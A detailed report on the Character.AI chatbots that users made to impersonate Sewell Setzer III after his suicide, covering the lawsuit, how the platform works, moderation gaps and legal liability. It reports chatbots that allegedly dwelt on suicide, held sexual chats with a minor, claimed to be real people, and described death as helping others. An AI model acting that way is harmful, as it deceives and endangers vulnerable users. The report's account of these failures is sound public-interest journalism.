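# The Character.AI chatbots that imitated Sewell Setzer III after his death

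## Sewell Setzer's death, the lawsuit and how users make chatbots on Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. For the last ten months of his life, he had talked with chatbots on Character.AI, a website and app where users design chatbots for themselves and others. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the platform's maker, Character Technologies, Inc., in October 2024. In March 2025, while the suit was still before the court, chatbots with her son's name and photograph, made by other users, turned up on the same platform.

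Character.AI calls its chatbots characters. Each has a name, a picture and usually some descriptive text, mostly written by a user. The company's large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) generates the character's replies. Many characters come from fiction. The chatbots that imitated Setzer were impersonation chatbots, which present themselves as a particular real person, living or dead, without permission.

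### The death and the lawsuit

Most of what the public knows about Setzer's use of Character.AI comes from his mother's court papers, and no trial has tested it. As Garcia (2024) set out in her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, he began using the platform on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked mostly to characters named after figures in the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, chiefly one based on the queen Daenerys Targaryen. By early summer he had become withdrawn and had left his school basketball team, and late in the year he was paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who saw him five times that November and December diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, without knowing that he used Character.AI. On 23 February 2024, after trouble at school, his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, and his last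 messages went to the Daenerys character. (The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) gives the year of those messages as 2025. This is a misprint, since the complaint of October 2024 already records the death.)

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. The founders had left Google in 2021 to start Character Technologies and returned in August 2024 under a deal that also gave Google a licence to the startup's language model. By Garcia's account, the deal was worth $2.7 billion. She alleged that Google had contributed enough money, staff and technology to Character.AI to count as its co-creator.

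Garcia's case centred on product liability. She claimed that the platform was defective in design and that the company had failed to warn children and parents of its dangers. She also claimed negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and breach of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. A further negligence claim was based on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. She alleged that characters had held sexual conversations with Setzer, who had mentioned his age in chats, that the Daenerys character had repeatedly returned to the subject of suicide after he raised it, and that many characters insisted they were real people when asked. She also alleged that the company had presented the app as suitable for children of 12 until about July 2024.

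Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. Garcia therefore pleaded that her son's injuries came from the company's own software and not from anything another user had posted. Her complaint describes Character.AI as an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates the content.

In January 2025, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Futurism, they mainly argued that a chatbot's output is speech, and that the First Amendment protects even speech that allegedly leads to a suicide. Character Technologies cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer Jonathan Blavin wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. The defendants also argued that Character.AI is not a product under product liability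 law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and the founders disputed the Florida court's jurisdiction over them. Judge Anne Conway had not yet ruled when the chatbots imitating Setzer appeared. In May 2025, she granted the motions only in part.

### How a user makes a character

Making a character in 2024 and early 2025 took very little work. The company's guide for creators, *Character Book*, describes a quick mode that takes less than a minute and an advanced mode for people who want finer control.

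The user starts with a name and a picture. Users could upload any image they liked, as Metz (2023) noted in *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion is one that lets people talk to Albert Einstein or Elon Musk*. If a user names a character "Albert Einstein" (the example in Garcia's complaint), the model can draw on what it has already learned about Einstein, even if the user writes nothing else. But the user has to supply the biography of someone who appears little or not at all in the training text.

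Creators can write text for a character in several fields. The tagline is a single line that appears under the name in listings. The description holds up to 500 characters of text. The greeting opens every conversation. The definition can run to 32,000 characters and usually contains sample dialogue for the model to imitate. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2026) found descriptions on only 33% of the characters they collected and definitions on 4%, so a typical character consists of a name, a picture and a greeting.

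According to Garcia, Character.AI later added a voice feature, Character Voice, for paying subscribers around November 2023 and for all users in March 2024. *Character AI’s Generative AI Chatbots Learn to Speak Aloud* (2024) quotes the company's launch announcement: "We're looking forward to seeing what use cases our Community comes up with." A creator could accept a default voice, choose one from a shared library or make a new one by uploading a recording or speaking into the app's microphone.

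Users could create a voice from a clear clip of 10 to 15 seconds, according to Digital Trends' *How to use voice in Character.AI*. Almost any video of a person talking would contain enough sound. The platform turned the clip into a synthetic voice, which the user could attach to a character and, after one extra confirmation, make public. The guide lists no step requiring users to show that the voice is their own or that the speaker has agreed. In June 2024 the company added Character Calls, which Reuters described as free two-way voice calls with characters. Digital Trends put the voice library at more than a million voices from the company and its users.

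Last, the user chooses who can talk to the character. A private character is open only to its creator, and an unlisted one only to people with the link. A public character is open to everyone and appears in search, so someone who searches for a person's name can find a chatbot of that person without knowing who made it.

When a visitor opens the character, the interface displays the greeting with the creator's username beside it, along with chat starters, which are opening questions the visitor can use. Garcia's complaint, the Digital Trends guide and Lee and Joseph's study list the fields for creating a character, and none includes a field for chat starters. This suggests that the starters come from the platform's software rather than the creator.

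From then on the model generates the character's side of the conversation. *Character Book* names four influences on a reply: what the creator entered, ratings from earlier conversations, the visitor's description of themselves (a "persona"), and the conversation so far. The model can depart from the creator's text, partly because language models produce likely continuations of a text and do not execute its instructions as a program would. Garcia alleged that characters often did not follow their creators' instructions, and that in her lawyers' tests a character told not to behave sexually did so anyway. Until 2024 the company built its own model. Garcia's complaint, citing press reports, alleges that after the Google deal it moved to adapting open models from other developers, such as Meta's Llama.

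Character.AI does not let creators see other users' conversations with their characters (its published answer to the question was "No!"). Creators can check only how many people have talked to a character, so someone who made a chatbot of a real person would not know what it told strangers in that person's name.

| Source | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| User who creates the character | Name, picture, tagline, description, greeting, definition; a voice clip if wanted; the choice of public, unlisted or private |
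| The company's model | Every reply after the greeting |
| The interface | Chat starters, search results and recommendations, the creator's username beside the greeting, typing dots while a reply is on its way, a notice that what characters say is made up |

Garcia argues that the company controls all characters, whoever created them, because its model produces nearly all their words. The court similarly described custom characters as relying mainly on the platform's programming and training data, though at that stage it had to take her allegations as true. But a user still had to choose Setzer's name and upload his photograph to create a chatbot of him.

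The way users make chatbots has changed little since. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families on the Welsh Government's education site, still describes making one with a name, a profile picture and a description, and warns that some users make versions of real people. However, the company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, as Lee and Joseph note.

### How large the platform is and what its users make

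Character.AI was already very large before Setzer's death. Metz reported that in May 2023 the company counted close to 200 million visits a month and more than 10 million characters. In a court filing that Garcia (2025) attached to her *Testimony of Megan Garcia* before a US Senate subcommittee, her lawyers wrote that the platform had nearly two million daily users in 2023, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. They also wrote that Setzer had created characters himself, as well as talking to other people's. By October 2024, the month of the lawsuit, the platform had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a New York Times figure cited by Lee and Joseph. They also cite an estimate from the web-traffic firm SimilarWeb that over half were 24 or younger.

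Lee and Joseph, two researchers at the University at Buffalo, conducted the first large-scale study of what Character.AI users make. Between 11 July 2024 and 15 January 2025, they ran a program that started with the creators featured on the homepage and repeatedly moved on to the accounts each user followed, reaching about 1.27 million users. It took up to five randomly chosen characters from each user, for a total of just over three million. The analysis covers the 2,135,118 greetings that were mainly in English and longer than 50 letters.

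Most people who make characters on Character.AI are ordinary users with small audiences. The median user in the sample had four followers and two characters, and the median character had 373 interactions. But 1.6% of the characters drew more than 80% of all interactions, and the most popular one, Scaramouche, had 457 million chats.

To find out what the characters portray, Lee and Joseph extracted the names of people and works from the greetings, grouped names that often occurred together, and used language models to match the groups to "fandoms", the followings of particular stories, games or celebrities. One of them then reviewed the labels by hand. On a loose count, 53.8% of characters mention a name tied to a fandom. The share falls to 25.5% on a strict count, which requires a full name or at least two names from the same fandom. The strict figure is safer because, in a check against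 human readers, every character that met the strict test belonged to a fandom, and the method had picked the right one 92% of the time.

Anime and other animated series account for 39% of the interactions with these fandom characters, and video games for 17%. Outside the fandoms, Lee and Joseph found a lot of romance (school crushes, arranged marriages, difficult boyfriends) and characters that play therapists. Greetings also tend to put the user in the weaker position. Human readers judged the user less powerful than the other figures in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%.

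Chatbots of celebrities, athletes and K-pop musicians together account for about a tenth of the fandom interactions on Character.AI, or 2.2 billion. Users were routinely talking to imitations of real people well before anyone made a chatbot of Setzer.

These numbers are very little help in estimating how many characters imitate private people, however. The crawl reached only public characters and probably favoured popular ones. More importantly, the method discarded any name that appeared in 25 or fewer greetings, so it counted pop stars but not classmates, former partners or the dead children of strangers. A handful of characters named after one teenager would not have shown up in the results, and nobody outside the company has published a count of such characters.

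## The chatbots found in March 2025 and their removal

On 19 March 2025, Megan Garcia found a chatbot that imitated her dead son on Character.AI. Her lawyers searched the app and found several more. By the next afternoon, three of the chatbots were gone and a fourth had stopped working.

Two reporters covered the discovery at the time. Nolan's *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (2025) appeared in the business magazine Fortune on 20 March. Harrison Dupré's *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User* appeared on the technology news site Futurism and included screenshots of two profiles, published with the family's permission. Other details come from Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group that challenges AI companies. Its director, Meetali Jain, provided more information sixteen months later in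 an interview for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026).

### Who found them

According to Nolan, Garcia discovered the first chatbot and the lawyers then found the others with a simple search. The lawyers did not mention Garcia in their statement to Harrison Dupré, writing that "our team discovered several chatbots". The two versions are compatible, and Jain's interview supports Nolan's order of events. Jain recalled that Garcia phoned to tell her there were now chatbots of Garcia's son on Character.AI. Jain said she then logged in and saw several herself. Nobody has explained how Garcia found the first one.

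The interview is less reliable on dates. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism places the phone call several months after Setzer's death, when Jain had recently taken on the case. But by March 2025 Setzer had been dead for more than a year, and the Bureau itself dates Garcia's first contact with Jain to May 2024.

Harrison Dupré counted at least four public characters, each made by a different user. Nolan counted three that were gone and one that remained, so both reporters probably saw the same four, though neither listed them all. There may have been more, because private and unlisted characters do not appear in searches, and a search for Setzer's name could miss a character that had his picture but a different name.

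Harrison Dupré also found that accounts registered as belonging to minors could access all four chatbots. A teenager who had read about Setzer's death could therefore look him up on the platform and end up talking to an imitation of him. Harrison Dupré (2026) later recalled in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company had presented Character.AI as safe for users aged 13 and over. Neither reporter gave the creators' ages or identities, so their reports do not show whether minors made the chatbots.

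### What the chatbots contained

The three deleted characters all had Setzer's name and picture, according to Nolan. The fourth, called "Sewell", also had his picture. Neither reporter says where the creators got the photographs.

One creator described a character as a "tribute" and used details from the lawsuit in its public profile, which Harrison Dupré quotes in part. The creator described Setzer as "obsessed" with *Game of Thrones*, set a scene in which he goes to school the next day, and asked whether the user would "be able to free him from C.AI" (Character.AI), the platform that his mother blames for his death.

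Harrison Dupré took this as an attempt to turn the death into a game. The wording supports her reading, since it gives the user a goal and leaves the outcome open. It is harder to judge whether the creator meant the word "tribute" sincerely, because a rescue story could come from clumsy sympathy as well as from mockery, and neither reporter quotes the creator.

Some of the other material openly mocked Setzer's attachment to the Daenerys character. Nolan reviewed the accounts and their messages, one of which read "Get out of my room, I'm talking to my AI girlfriend". In another, "his AI gf" had ended the relationship. A third message, which was not mocking, was only a plea for help.

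Nolan describes these as automated messages but does not say whether they were greetings written by the chatbots' creators or later replies from the company's model. The line about the break-up refers to Setzer in the third person and reads more like a creator's writing than a reply from a character playing him. So at least some of the mockery probably came from users rather than the model.

The chat starters, by contrast, were small talk. The interface showed Setzer's photograph alongside suggested questions for the chatbot, such as which superpower it would choose for a day or which skill it would like to master instantly. These questions have no connection with Setzer and would suit almost any character, as one would expect if the platform's software produces them automatically.

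Neither reporter says when the users made the characters. But the tribute refers to the lawsuit, so it had been online for five months at most. The jokes about an AI girlfriend probably date from the same period, because the lawsuit made Setzer's attachment to the Daenerys character widely known.

### The claim that the chatbots used his voice

Garcia's lawyers also claimed that the chatbots could speak in Setzer's voice, which neither reporter confirmed. The lawyers' wording is "a two way call feature with his cloned voice" in the statement that Harrison Dupré published and "a call feature with a bot using his voice" in the version that Nolan published. Neither version explains how the lawyers knew that the voice was his.

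The platform already offered voice calls with characters, so the call feature was not specific to these chatbots. It would matter more if a creator had given any of them a voice made from recordings of Setzer.

In her 2026 interview with The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Jain said she had started a conversation with one of the characters and that the voice was "eerily similar". She asked it how it felt about Setzer's family missing him terribly. By her account, it replied that it missed them too, but thought it could "help more people in this consciousness". She said the answer had chilled her and she had not been able to forget it.

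Jain's question introduced the idea of a grieving family, and the model continued the scene in character, so the reply is not evidence about Setzer himself. But a friend or relative could have received the same answer, and so could a teenager in distress, for whom a description of death as a way of helping people would have been dangerous.

Jain's impression of the voice is weak evidence of cloning. Garcia first contacted her about three months after Setzer died, so she presumably knew his voice only from recordings. She was also his family's lawyer and was describing a conversation from more than a year before. Garcia would have been a better judge, but in her published statement she mentions her son's "image and likeness" but not a voice.

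The lawyers' claim about the voice is plausible but unproven. Nobody reported where the audio came from or reported testing it. A creator with a short recording of Setzer could easily have cloned his voice, but the creator could also have chosen a voice from the shared library that happened to sound like a teenage boy. The company's upload records or a comparison of the chatbot's voice with family recordings might have settled the question. The company did not mention the voice in its statement.

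### How the chatbots came down

The lawyers and Futurism each say the removal followed their own contact with the company. Jain told Nolan that her team had notified Character Technologies, and that the company had acknowledged the chatbots broke its terms of service and was working on taking them down. Harrison Dupré wrote that the chatbots disappeared soon after Futurism sent the company questions and links to them.

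Both contacts may have contributed to the removal. Neither reporter gives the times of the messages, so it is unclear which reached the company first. The company sent Futurism and Fortune the same statement, that "the Characters you flagged for us have been removed", so "you flagged" is not good evidence that either reporter prompted the removal. If the company was already taking the chatbots down when it answered the lawyers, the reporters' questions could only have sped this up. But Jain is the only source for that answer.

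By the time Nolan wrote her article, three of the characters were gone. The one called "Sewell" still appeared in the app, but opening a chat with it produced an error message. Perhaps the company had disabled the character before its entry disappeared. Harrison Dupré describes the characters as deleted and mentions no exception.

Fortune published Nolan's article at 12:41 p.m. Eastern time on 20 March, so the company had disabled all four chatbots by the day after Garcia discovered them. The company responded quickly to a complaint, but nobody, including the company, said that its own moderators had found the chatbots before Garcia did. In October 2026, the week after the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy, Harrison Dupré wrote about its record again and called its general approach "deeply reactive", which fits what is known of this removal.

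### Garcia's response

In a long statement to Harrison Dupré, Garcia wrote that the first anniversary of her son's death had fallen in February and that he would have turned 16 at the end of March. She would not get to buy him his favourite vanilla cake or watch him pick out his first car. Seeing chatbots that mocked him on the company's own platform, she wrote, "traumatizes me all over again".

She then called the company reckless for releasing Character.AI without guardrails and for failing to enforce its own rules. She accused it of caring only about "farming" young users' data, and said that her son's life and death were not a game, entertainment, data or research.

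Garcia's main argument was about children's safety in general. If the company could not keep users from making a chatbot of her dead son, she asked, "how can we trust them to create products for kids that are safe?" The argument has some force because Character Technologies had been defending a lawsuit over Setzer's death for five months, and must have had more reason to watch for his name than for almost any other private individual's. Garcia also wrote that the company and Google "refuse to control their technology". The chatbots are evidence of a failure to enforce the rules, but they do not show that anyone at either company had decided to let them stay.

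Her lawyers told both reporters that Character.AI had "turned a blind eye" to chatbots of dead teenagers "to entice users". The company did know about such chatbots, because the press had reported on ones imitating other dead teenagers the previous October. But neither reporter found evidence that it knew about the Setzer chatbots before 19 March or had promoted them.

The lawyers also accused technology companies more broadly of exploiting people's pictures and digital identities. They argued that such products weaken people's control over who they are online, and that there would be more cases like this one without better legal protection.

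### The company's statement

A spokesperson for Character.AI sent both reporters the same two paragraphs. In them, the company said that it took safety seriously and wanted the platform to be "engaging and safe", and that users created hundreds of thousands of new characters every day. That is more than two every second, so people probably could not have checked each one by hand, though the company did not draw this conclusion.

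Only half a sentence of the statement dealt with the Setzer chatbots. In it, the company said it had removed the flagged characters because they violated its terms of service, but did not say which term. Harrison Dupré notes that the terms clearly prohibited impersonation.

More generally, the company said it was constantly adding to its blocklist to keep users from creating "this type of Character". A blocklist is a list of names or terms that a platform uses to stop or remove matching characters. "This type of Character" could mean chatbots of Setzer, of dead children or of any real person. The company did not say whether Setzer's name was on the list before 19 March or had been added since.

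The company also said that a "dedicated Trust and Safety team" moderated characters both proactively and in response to user reports. It was still building that team in October 2024, when the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* appeared. The spokesperson added that the company was introducing more moderation tools, but didn't name any. Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

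Harrison Dupré pointed out that the statement did not specifically mention Setzer or his family. It also contained no apology and no facts about the characters, such as how long they had been online, whether the company had acted against the users who made them, or whether it had searched for others. The company may have been cautious because Garcia's lawsuit was still in progress and anything it said about her son could have been used in court, but this would not explain why it left out facts about the characters.

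The company also did not say how many people had talked to the chatbots, although it could probably have found out easily, since the platform counts each character's interactions. In *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, published in October, Nolan (2025) cited a count of more than 3,000 conversations for a chatbot of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. She also mentioned the Setzer chatbots but gave no count for them, and neither she nor Harrison Dupré had published one in March.

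## Why the rule against impersonation did not keep the chatbots off

Character.AI's terms of service already prohibited impersonation when users made the chatbots of Setzer. In October 2024, the BBC quoted the terms as banning any use of the platform to "impersonate any person or entity". Harrison Dupré noted in March 2025 that the company's website showed no update to the terms since at least October 2023, so the same wording was almost certainly still in force.

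Although the words "any person" don't explicitly include the dead, the company applied them to the dead. It said the chatbots imitating Setzer broke its terms, and had said much the same five months earlier about a chatbot imitating Jennifer Crecente, a murdered 18-year-old. A loophole in the wording therefore doesn't explain how the Setzer chatbots got onto the platform.

The company revised its terms on 27 August 2025. Terms.Law (2026), a website that publishes automated readings of companies' terms, summarises the new version as a ban on using a real person's name, likeness or persona without permission, except for parody or commentary. The separate community guidelines contain a similar rule. ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, a May 2026 record from a service that monitors such documents, shows that this rule bars users from impersonating "public figures or private individuals"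 and from using anyone's name or likeness "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". The company does not define those contexts. The rule still does not mention the dead, so it is unclear who could give permission for them.

A more serious problem was that the company left up most of the chatbots it had banned. Taken literally, the old rule prohibited chatbots of Albert Einstein, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, which were some of the best known on the platform. In October 2024, the Financial Times reported that the company would focus on chatbots in the style of "various characters and celebrities", as quoted in Futurism's *An AI Company Published a Chatbot Based on a Murdered Woman*. In practice, the rule gave the company grounds to remove a character when somebody objected. A teenager browsing thousands of celebrity chatbots could easily have concluded that chatbots of real people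 were allowed.

### How the company enforces the rule

The company can act against an impersonation chatbot at several stages, from its creation to the punishment of its maker, but has disclosed little about any of them.

The company can first catch an impersonation when a user saves a new character. If the blocklist works as the company described it, software checks at least the name at that point. The company has not said whether the software also checks the description, greeting or picture, or whether a person reviews any characters before they become public. ConductAtlas once quoted the terms as saying that the company does not screen content in advance, but has since withdrawn its quotations from that document.

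Character.AI says it uses "industry-standard" blocklists and its own custom lists, but it has not published any of them or explained who decides what goes on them.

Once a character is public, the company relies on proactive moderation and on reports from users. It has never published how many impersonation chatbots its own staff or software find. Reports only work if someone sees the chatbot and objects to it. Most people who talk to an imitation of a real person have chosen to do so, while the relatives who would object may never have opened the app. Crecente's father found out about the chatbot of his daughter only because he had set up a Google Alert, which notified him of new web pages containing her name.

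Character.AI can remove chatbots quickly after a complaint, as it did with the Setzer chatbots, but it is less clear what happens to the users who make them. By 2026, the company's guidelines allowed it to suspend users, ban them permanently or report them to the police, according to ConductAtlas, which found no appeal process in the document. The company has not said whether it penalised anyone over the Setzer chatbots. In Crecente's case it promised to "examine whether further action is warranted", and nobody has reported the result. If the company deletes only the character, the user can make another in under a minute.

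### Was the platform too large to check?

If users made 200,000 characters a day, at the low end of the "hundreds of thousands" in the company's statement, and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the reviews would take about 1,670 hours a day, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. To cover weekends too, the company would need roughly 290 reviewers working five days a week, before allowing for holidays or illness. Employing them would be a big expense for a startup.

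The company could instead review only the 1.6% of characters that draw most of the interactions, as they became popular. It would then have 3,200 to check each day, which would take about 27 hours of work, or three to four shifts. This might have caught a chatbot of George Floyd that had more than 13,300 chats when a reporter found it, but it would have missed the chatbot of Crecente, which had fewer than 70.

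Reviewers could easily have missed the Setzer chatbots too. A reviewer who didn't recognize him and spent half a minute on a character called "Sewell", with a photograph of a boy, could not tell that the boy was real.

Character.AI already knew Setzer's name from its own court case, which had been going on for five months, so it did not need reviewers to recognise him. Adding the name to the blocklist would have taken almost no effort, because software can check names against a list in a fraction of a second, however many characters users create. The platform's size is therefore a poor excuse for missing the chatbots of Setzer, though it would be a reasonable one if the company had never heard of him.

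In late 2024 the company also deleted many characters that users had based on Warner Bros. Discovery's films and series, according to Harrison Dupré in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They’re Not Coming Back*. The deletions heavily affected characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially versions of Daenerys Targaryen, the character Setzer had talked to. The company cited copyright and its own policies, and said it would add the deleted characters to its custom blocklists. It did not say whether Warner Bros. Discovery had asked for the removals. Setzer's mother found chatbots of him a few months after these deletions.

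Disney later got a similar result. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a Variety report that Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in autumn 2025, and that the company said it had removed Disney's characters. Drew Crecente had no legal department like Disney's and relied on his brother's post on X.

### What a blocklist can catch

The Warner Bros. deletions also showed that a list of names is easy to get around. Harrison Dupré found that most characters called "Sirius Black" or "Severus Snape" were gone, but "Sirius Orion Black", "Husband Snape" and "Dad Snape" remained. Some users referred to Harry Potter as "the boy who lived". Graphika's *Character Flaws*, a study of harmful chatbots on Character.AI and four other platforms, lists alternative spellings among the tricks creators use to evade moderators.

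Setzer's full name may therefore have already been on the blocklist in March 2025. Harrison Dupré wrote that the chatbots used "variations" of his name, and "Sewell" is the only exact title that either reporter gives. If the list contained "Sewell Setzer III" and the software looked only for exact matches, "Sewell Setzer" would have got through. That would hardly be better than never listing him, since his mother's lawyers found the chatbots with a simple search that the company could have run every day.

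It is harder to decide how much of a name to block. Hardly anyone else is called Sewell Setzer, so blocking the full name would inconvenience almost nobody. Blocking "Sewell" alone would also stop characters based on Anna Sewell, who wrote *Black Beauty*, and any invented character with that name. Blocking a more common first name, such as Molly or Brianna, would stop a huge number of innocent characters along with a handful of harmful ones.

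The company could look more closely at characters named "Sewell" without blocking the name. Its software might hold one for human review if the profile also mentioned *Game of Thrones*, an AI girlfriend or "C.AI". It might also compare uploaded pictures with published photographs of Setzer, which would be especially useful for catching a character with his face and a different name. The company has not indicated whether it did either of these things.

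### The earlier warnings

Users had imitated other dead people on Character.AI without their families' permission before they imitated Setzer. Relatives and reporters had found several cases in the last three months of 2024. The main accounts are Futurism's coverage of Crecente, the BBC's coverage of two British teenagers, The Daily Dot's *George Floyd chatbots pop up on AI site already facing criticism* (2024), and Harrison Dupré's summary of her investigation into chatbots about school shootings.

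| Person imitated | Found | Finder | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Crecente, murdered in 2006 at 18 | October 2024 | Her father | Said the chatbot broke its policies and deleted it after her uncle complained on X |
| George Floyd, murdered by a police officer in 2020 | October 2024 | The Daily Dot | Flagged two chatbots for removal |
| Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14, and Brianna Ghey, murdered at 16 | October 2024 | The Telegraph | Deleted the chatbots after learning of them |
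| Victims of shootings at Sandy Hook, Columbine, Robb Elementary and other schools | December 2024 | Futurism | Removed only some of those that Futurism flagged |

The chatbot of Crecente had little in common with her. Its profile listed knowledge of video games, technology and journalism, which fits her uncle Brian, a former editor of the gaming site Kotaku, much better than a girl in her last year of school. In a blog post, he asked why it was up to "the grieving and the aggrieved" to report such things and hope that the company would act.

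One of the two Floyd chatbots told The Daily Dot that "powerful people" had faked his death and that he was in witness protection. The other said he was in heaven. Both had voices that seemed intended to resemble his. The platform's filters blocked many of their replies for breaking its guidelines, but the characters stayed up.

The school shooting characters are the most damaging case for the company because some stayed online after a reporter identified them. With Crecente and the British teenagers, the company could at least say that it acted as soon as it knew. It may have judged that some of the school shooting characters did not break its rules, but Harrison Dupré reports no such explanation.

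These cases are not a fair sample of the company's moderation. Reporters write about the chatbots they find, and if staff had deleted hundreds of others, nobody outside the company would know. But by the end of 2024, the company knew from these cases that users were making chatbots of young people whose deaths had been in the news, and it could have put the best-known names on its list.

It is unclear whether the company changed anything in response. In October 2024 it told The Daily Dot that it moderated characters proactively, using industry-standard blocklists and custom ones "that we regularly expand". It gave Fortune almost the same statement in March 2025.

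### Why minors could still reach the chatbots

In March 2025, Harrison Dupré found that minors' accounts could reach every one of the Setzer chatbots, even though the company had seemed by early that year to be keeping minors away from chatbots of real people. In *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*, she describes tests in which accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17 could not open characters based on Jeff Bezos or Billie Eilish, or on figures from *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, while an adult's account could open all of them.

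The article about the restrictions has no date. In it, Harrison Dupré refers to reporting from December and to a paper that Google DeepMind researchers had written the previous year and published "last April", so she must have written it in the first months of 2025. It probably came out before 19 March, because she does not mention the Setzer chatbots, which would have been highly relevant. If it came out later, the restriction could have been a response to the chatbots, and there would be nothing to explain.

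If the restriction came first, it probably covered only well-known names. The characters Harrison Dupré reports testing were all famous, and software can recognise Billie Eilish from a list much more easily than it can tell that an unfamiliar name belongs to a real boy. The company may also have restricted existing characters without checking new ones. It did not answer her questions, so these are guesses. In any case, her headline describes broader protection than her tests could establish.

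### What the company changed later

The largest change came on 29 October 2025, when the company announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by 25 November, Nolan reported. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. It also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Meetali Jain, Garcia's lawyer, called this a "good first step" but questioned how the company would verify ages and what a sudden loss of access might do to children dependent on the chatbots.

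This change limits who may chat but not whom a character may portray. An adult could still make a chatbot of a dead teenager, and other adults could still talk to it. A bereaved parent who searched for their child's name could still find it.

Officials have also questioned how well the change protects minors. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in January 2026 that children could still access open-ended chats by entering a false birth date, and that a new feature called Stories let them set up romantic and violent scenes between characters. In October 2026, after the company had filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the court that the limits were voluntary and incomplete and warned that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

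There is less evidence that the moderation of characters has improved. Outsiders were still finding chatbots for the company to remove in October 2025, two months after it revised its terms. That month, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot of Jeffrey Epstein, one of several that the company took down after the Bureau flagged them.

Kentucky blacked out many of the allegations in its lawsuit in January, then filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) fills few of the gaps, because its examples from the lawsuit mostly concern what characters told users. The nearest thing to evidence about moderation is a March 2025 email in which a user complained to the company's help centre about an aggressive and dangerous reply. At least one such complaint therefore reached the company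 in the month when Garcia found the chatbots imitating her son. Horwitz does not report what the company did about the complaint, or how staff review the characters that users make.

### Which portrayals a platform might allow

The company could have avoided some of these problems by banning every character based on a real person and enforcing the ban. But there are decent reasons to allow some of these characters. People have long mocked politicians by imitating them, and a chatbot of a president can also be satire. A pupil might learn from questioning a chatbot of Einstein. Some people may want to leave behind a chatbot of themselves, or agree to let their family make one, and it is hard to see why a platform should refuse a private memorial that everyone concerned has accepted.

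Each of these needs limits. Readers can usually recognise satire only if the creator labels it, so Cantina, another chatbot platform, allows parody of public figures in its *Community Guidelines and Policies* only when the character's name, description or behaviour makes the parody clear. Historical characters can mislead, as the chatbots of Floyd did, and the harm is greater when the person's family is alive to read what they say. For memorials, the platform would need some proof of consent. Setzer's mother had not given permission to the creator who called a chatbot of him a "tribute".

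An exception for commentary could still have made the rule harder to apply in Setzer's case. The "tribute" invited users to free him from Character.AI, and its creator might have defended this as a comment on the company. That defence is weak because anyone can criticise Character.AI without giving a chatbot the name and face of a dead 14-year-old. The other profiles mocked him without making any wider point.

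Cantina also prohibits chatbots that are, or appear to be, minors. A moderator can apply this rule without knowing who is in the picture, which removes the main difficulty with private individuals. The rule would have covered Setzer, Russell, Ghey and the children killed at Sandy Hook, but not Crecente, who was 18, or Floyd. It would be very unpopular on Character.AI, where many users write stories set in schools. The company could instead prohibit characters that combine a minor's apparent age with a realistic photograph, which would allow most of the fiction and still exclude all the reported chatbots of Setzer.

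## Who could be held responsible for the chatbots

No court has ruled on the chatbots that imitated Setzer. The complaint that Judge Conway considered in May 2025 was filed before they were created, and the case settled before trial. Garcia could in principle have sued the users who made the chatbots or the company that hosted them, but US law gives a dead child's parents few grounds for doing so. Most states, for example, don't allow defamation suits over false statements about the dead.

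### His name and photograph

The most obvious claim concerns Setzer's likeness, the features by which people recognise someone, such as a name, face or voice. Many US states give people a right of publicity, which lets them control commercial use of their likeness, and some, including Florida, where Setzer lived, extend it past death. Section 540.08 of Florida's statutes, *Unauthorized publication of name or likeness* (Florida Senate, 2025), prohibits using a person's name, photograph or other likeness without consent "for purposes of trade or for any commercial or advertising purpose". The protection lasts for 40 years after death, and a court can order the use to stop and award damages.

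Under the statute, the right to consent or sue after a death belongs to anyone with written authority to license the person's likeness. If nobody has that authority, it belongs to the surviving spouse and children. The statute does not mention surviving parents. A 14-year-old is very unlikely to have had a spouse, a child or a licensing agent, so probably nobody could sue under this law on Setzer's behalf.

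Garcia might have relied on another sentence in the statute, which says that a guardian or either parent gives consent for a minor. But this sentence most naturally refers to a living child. If so, she could have objected to a commercial use of her son's photograph while he was alive, but not after he died.

Even a parent with the right to sue would have to show a commercial use. The users who made the chatbots probably had no commercial purpose, since neither reporter mentions anyone making money from them. The case against the company is stronger because it sold subscriptions to a platform with many such characters. However, Florida courts read the requirement narrowly. They have held that the statute doesn't cover a film about real people, even one sold for profit, unless the film directly promotes a product or service.

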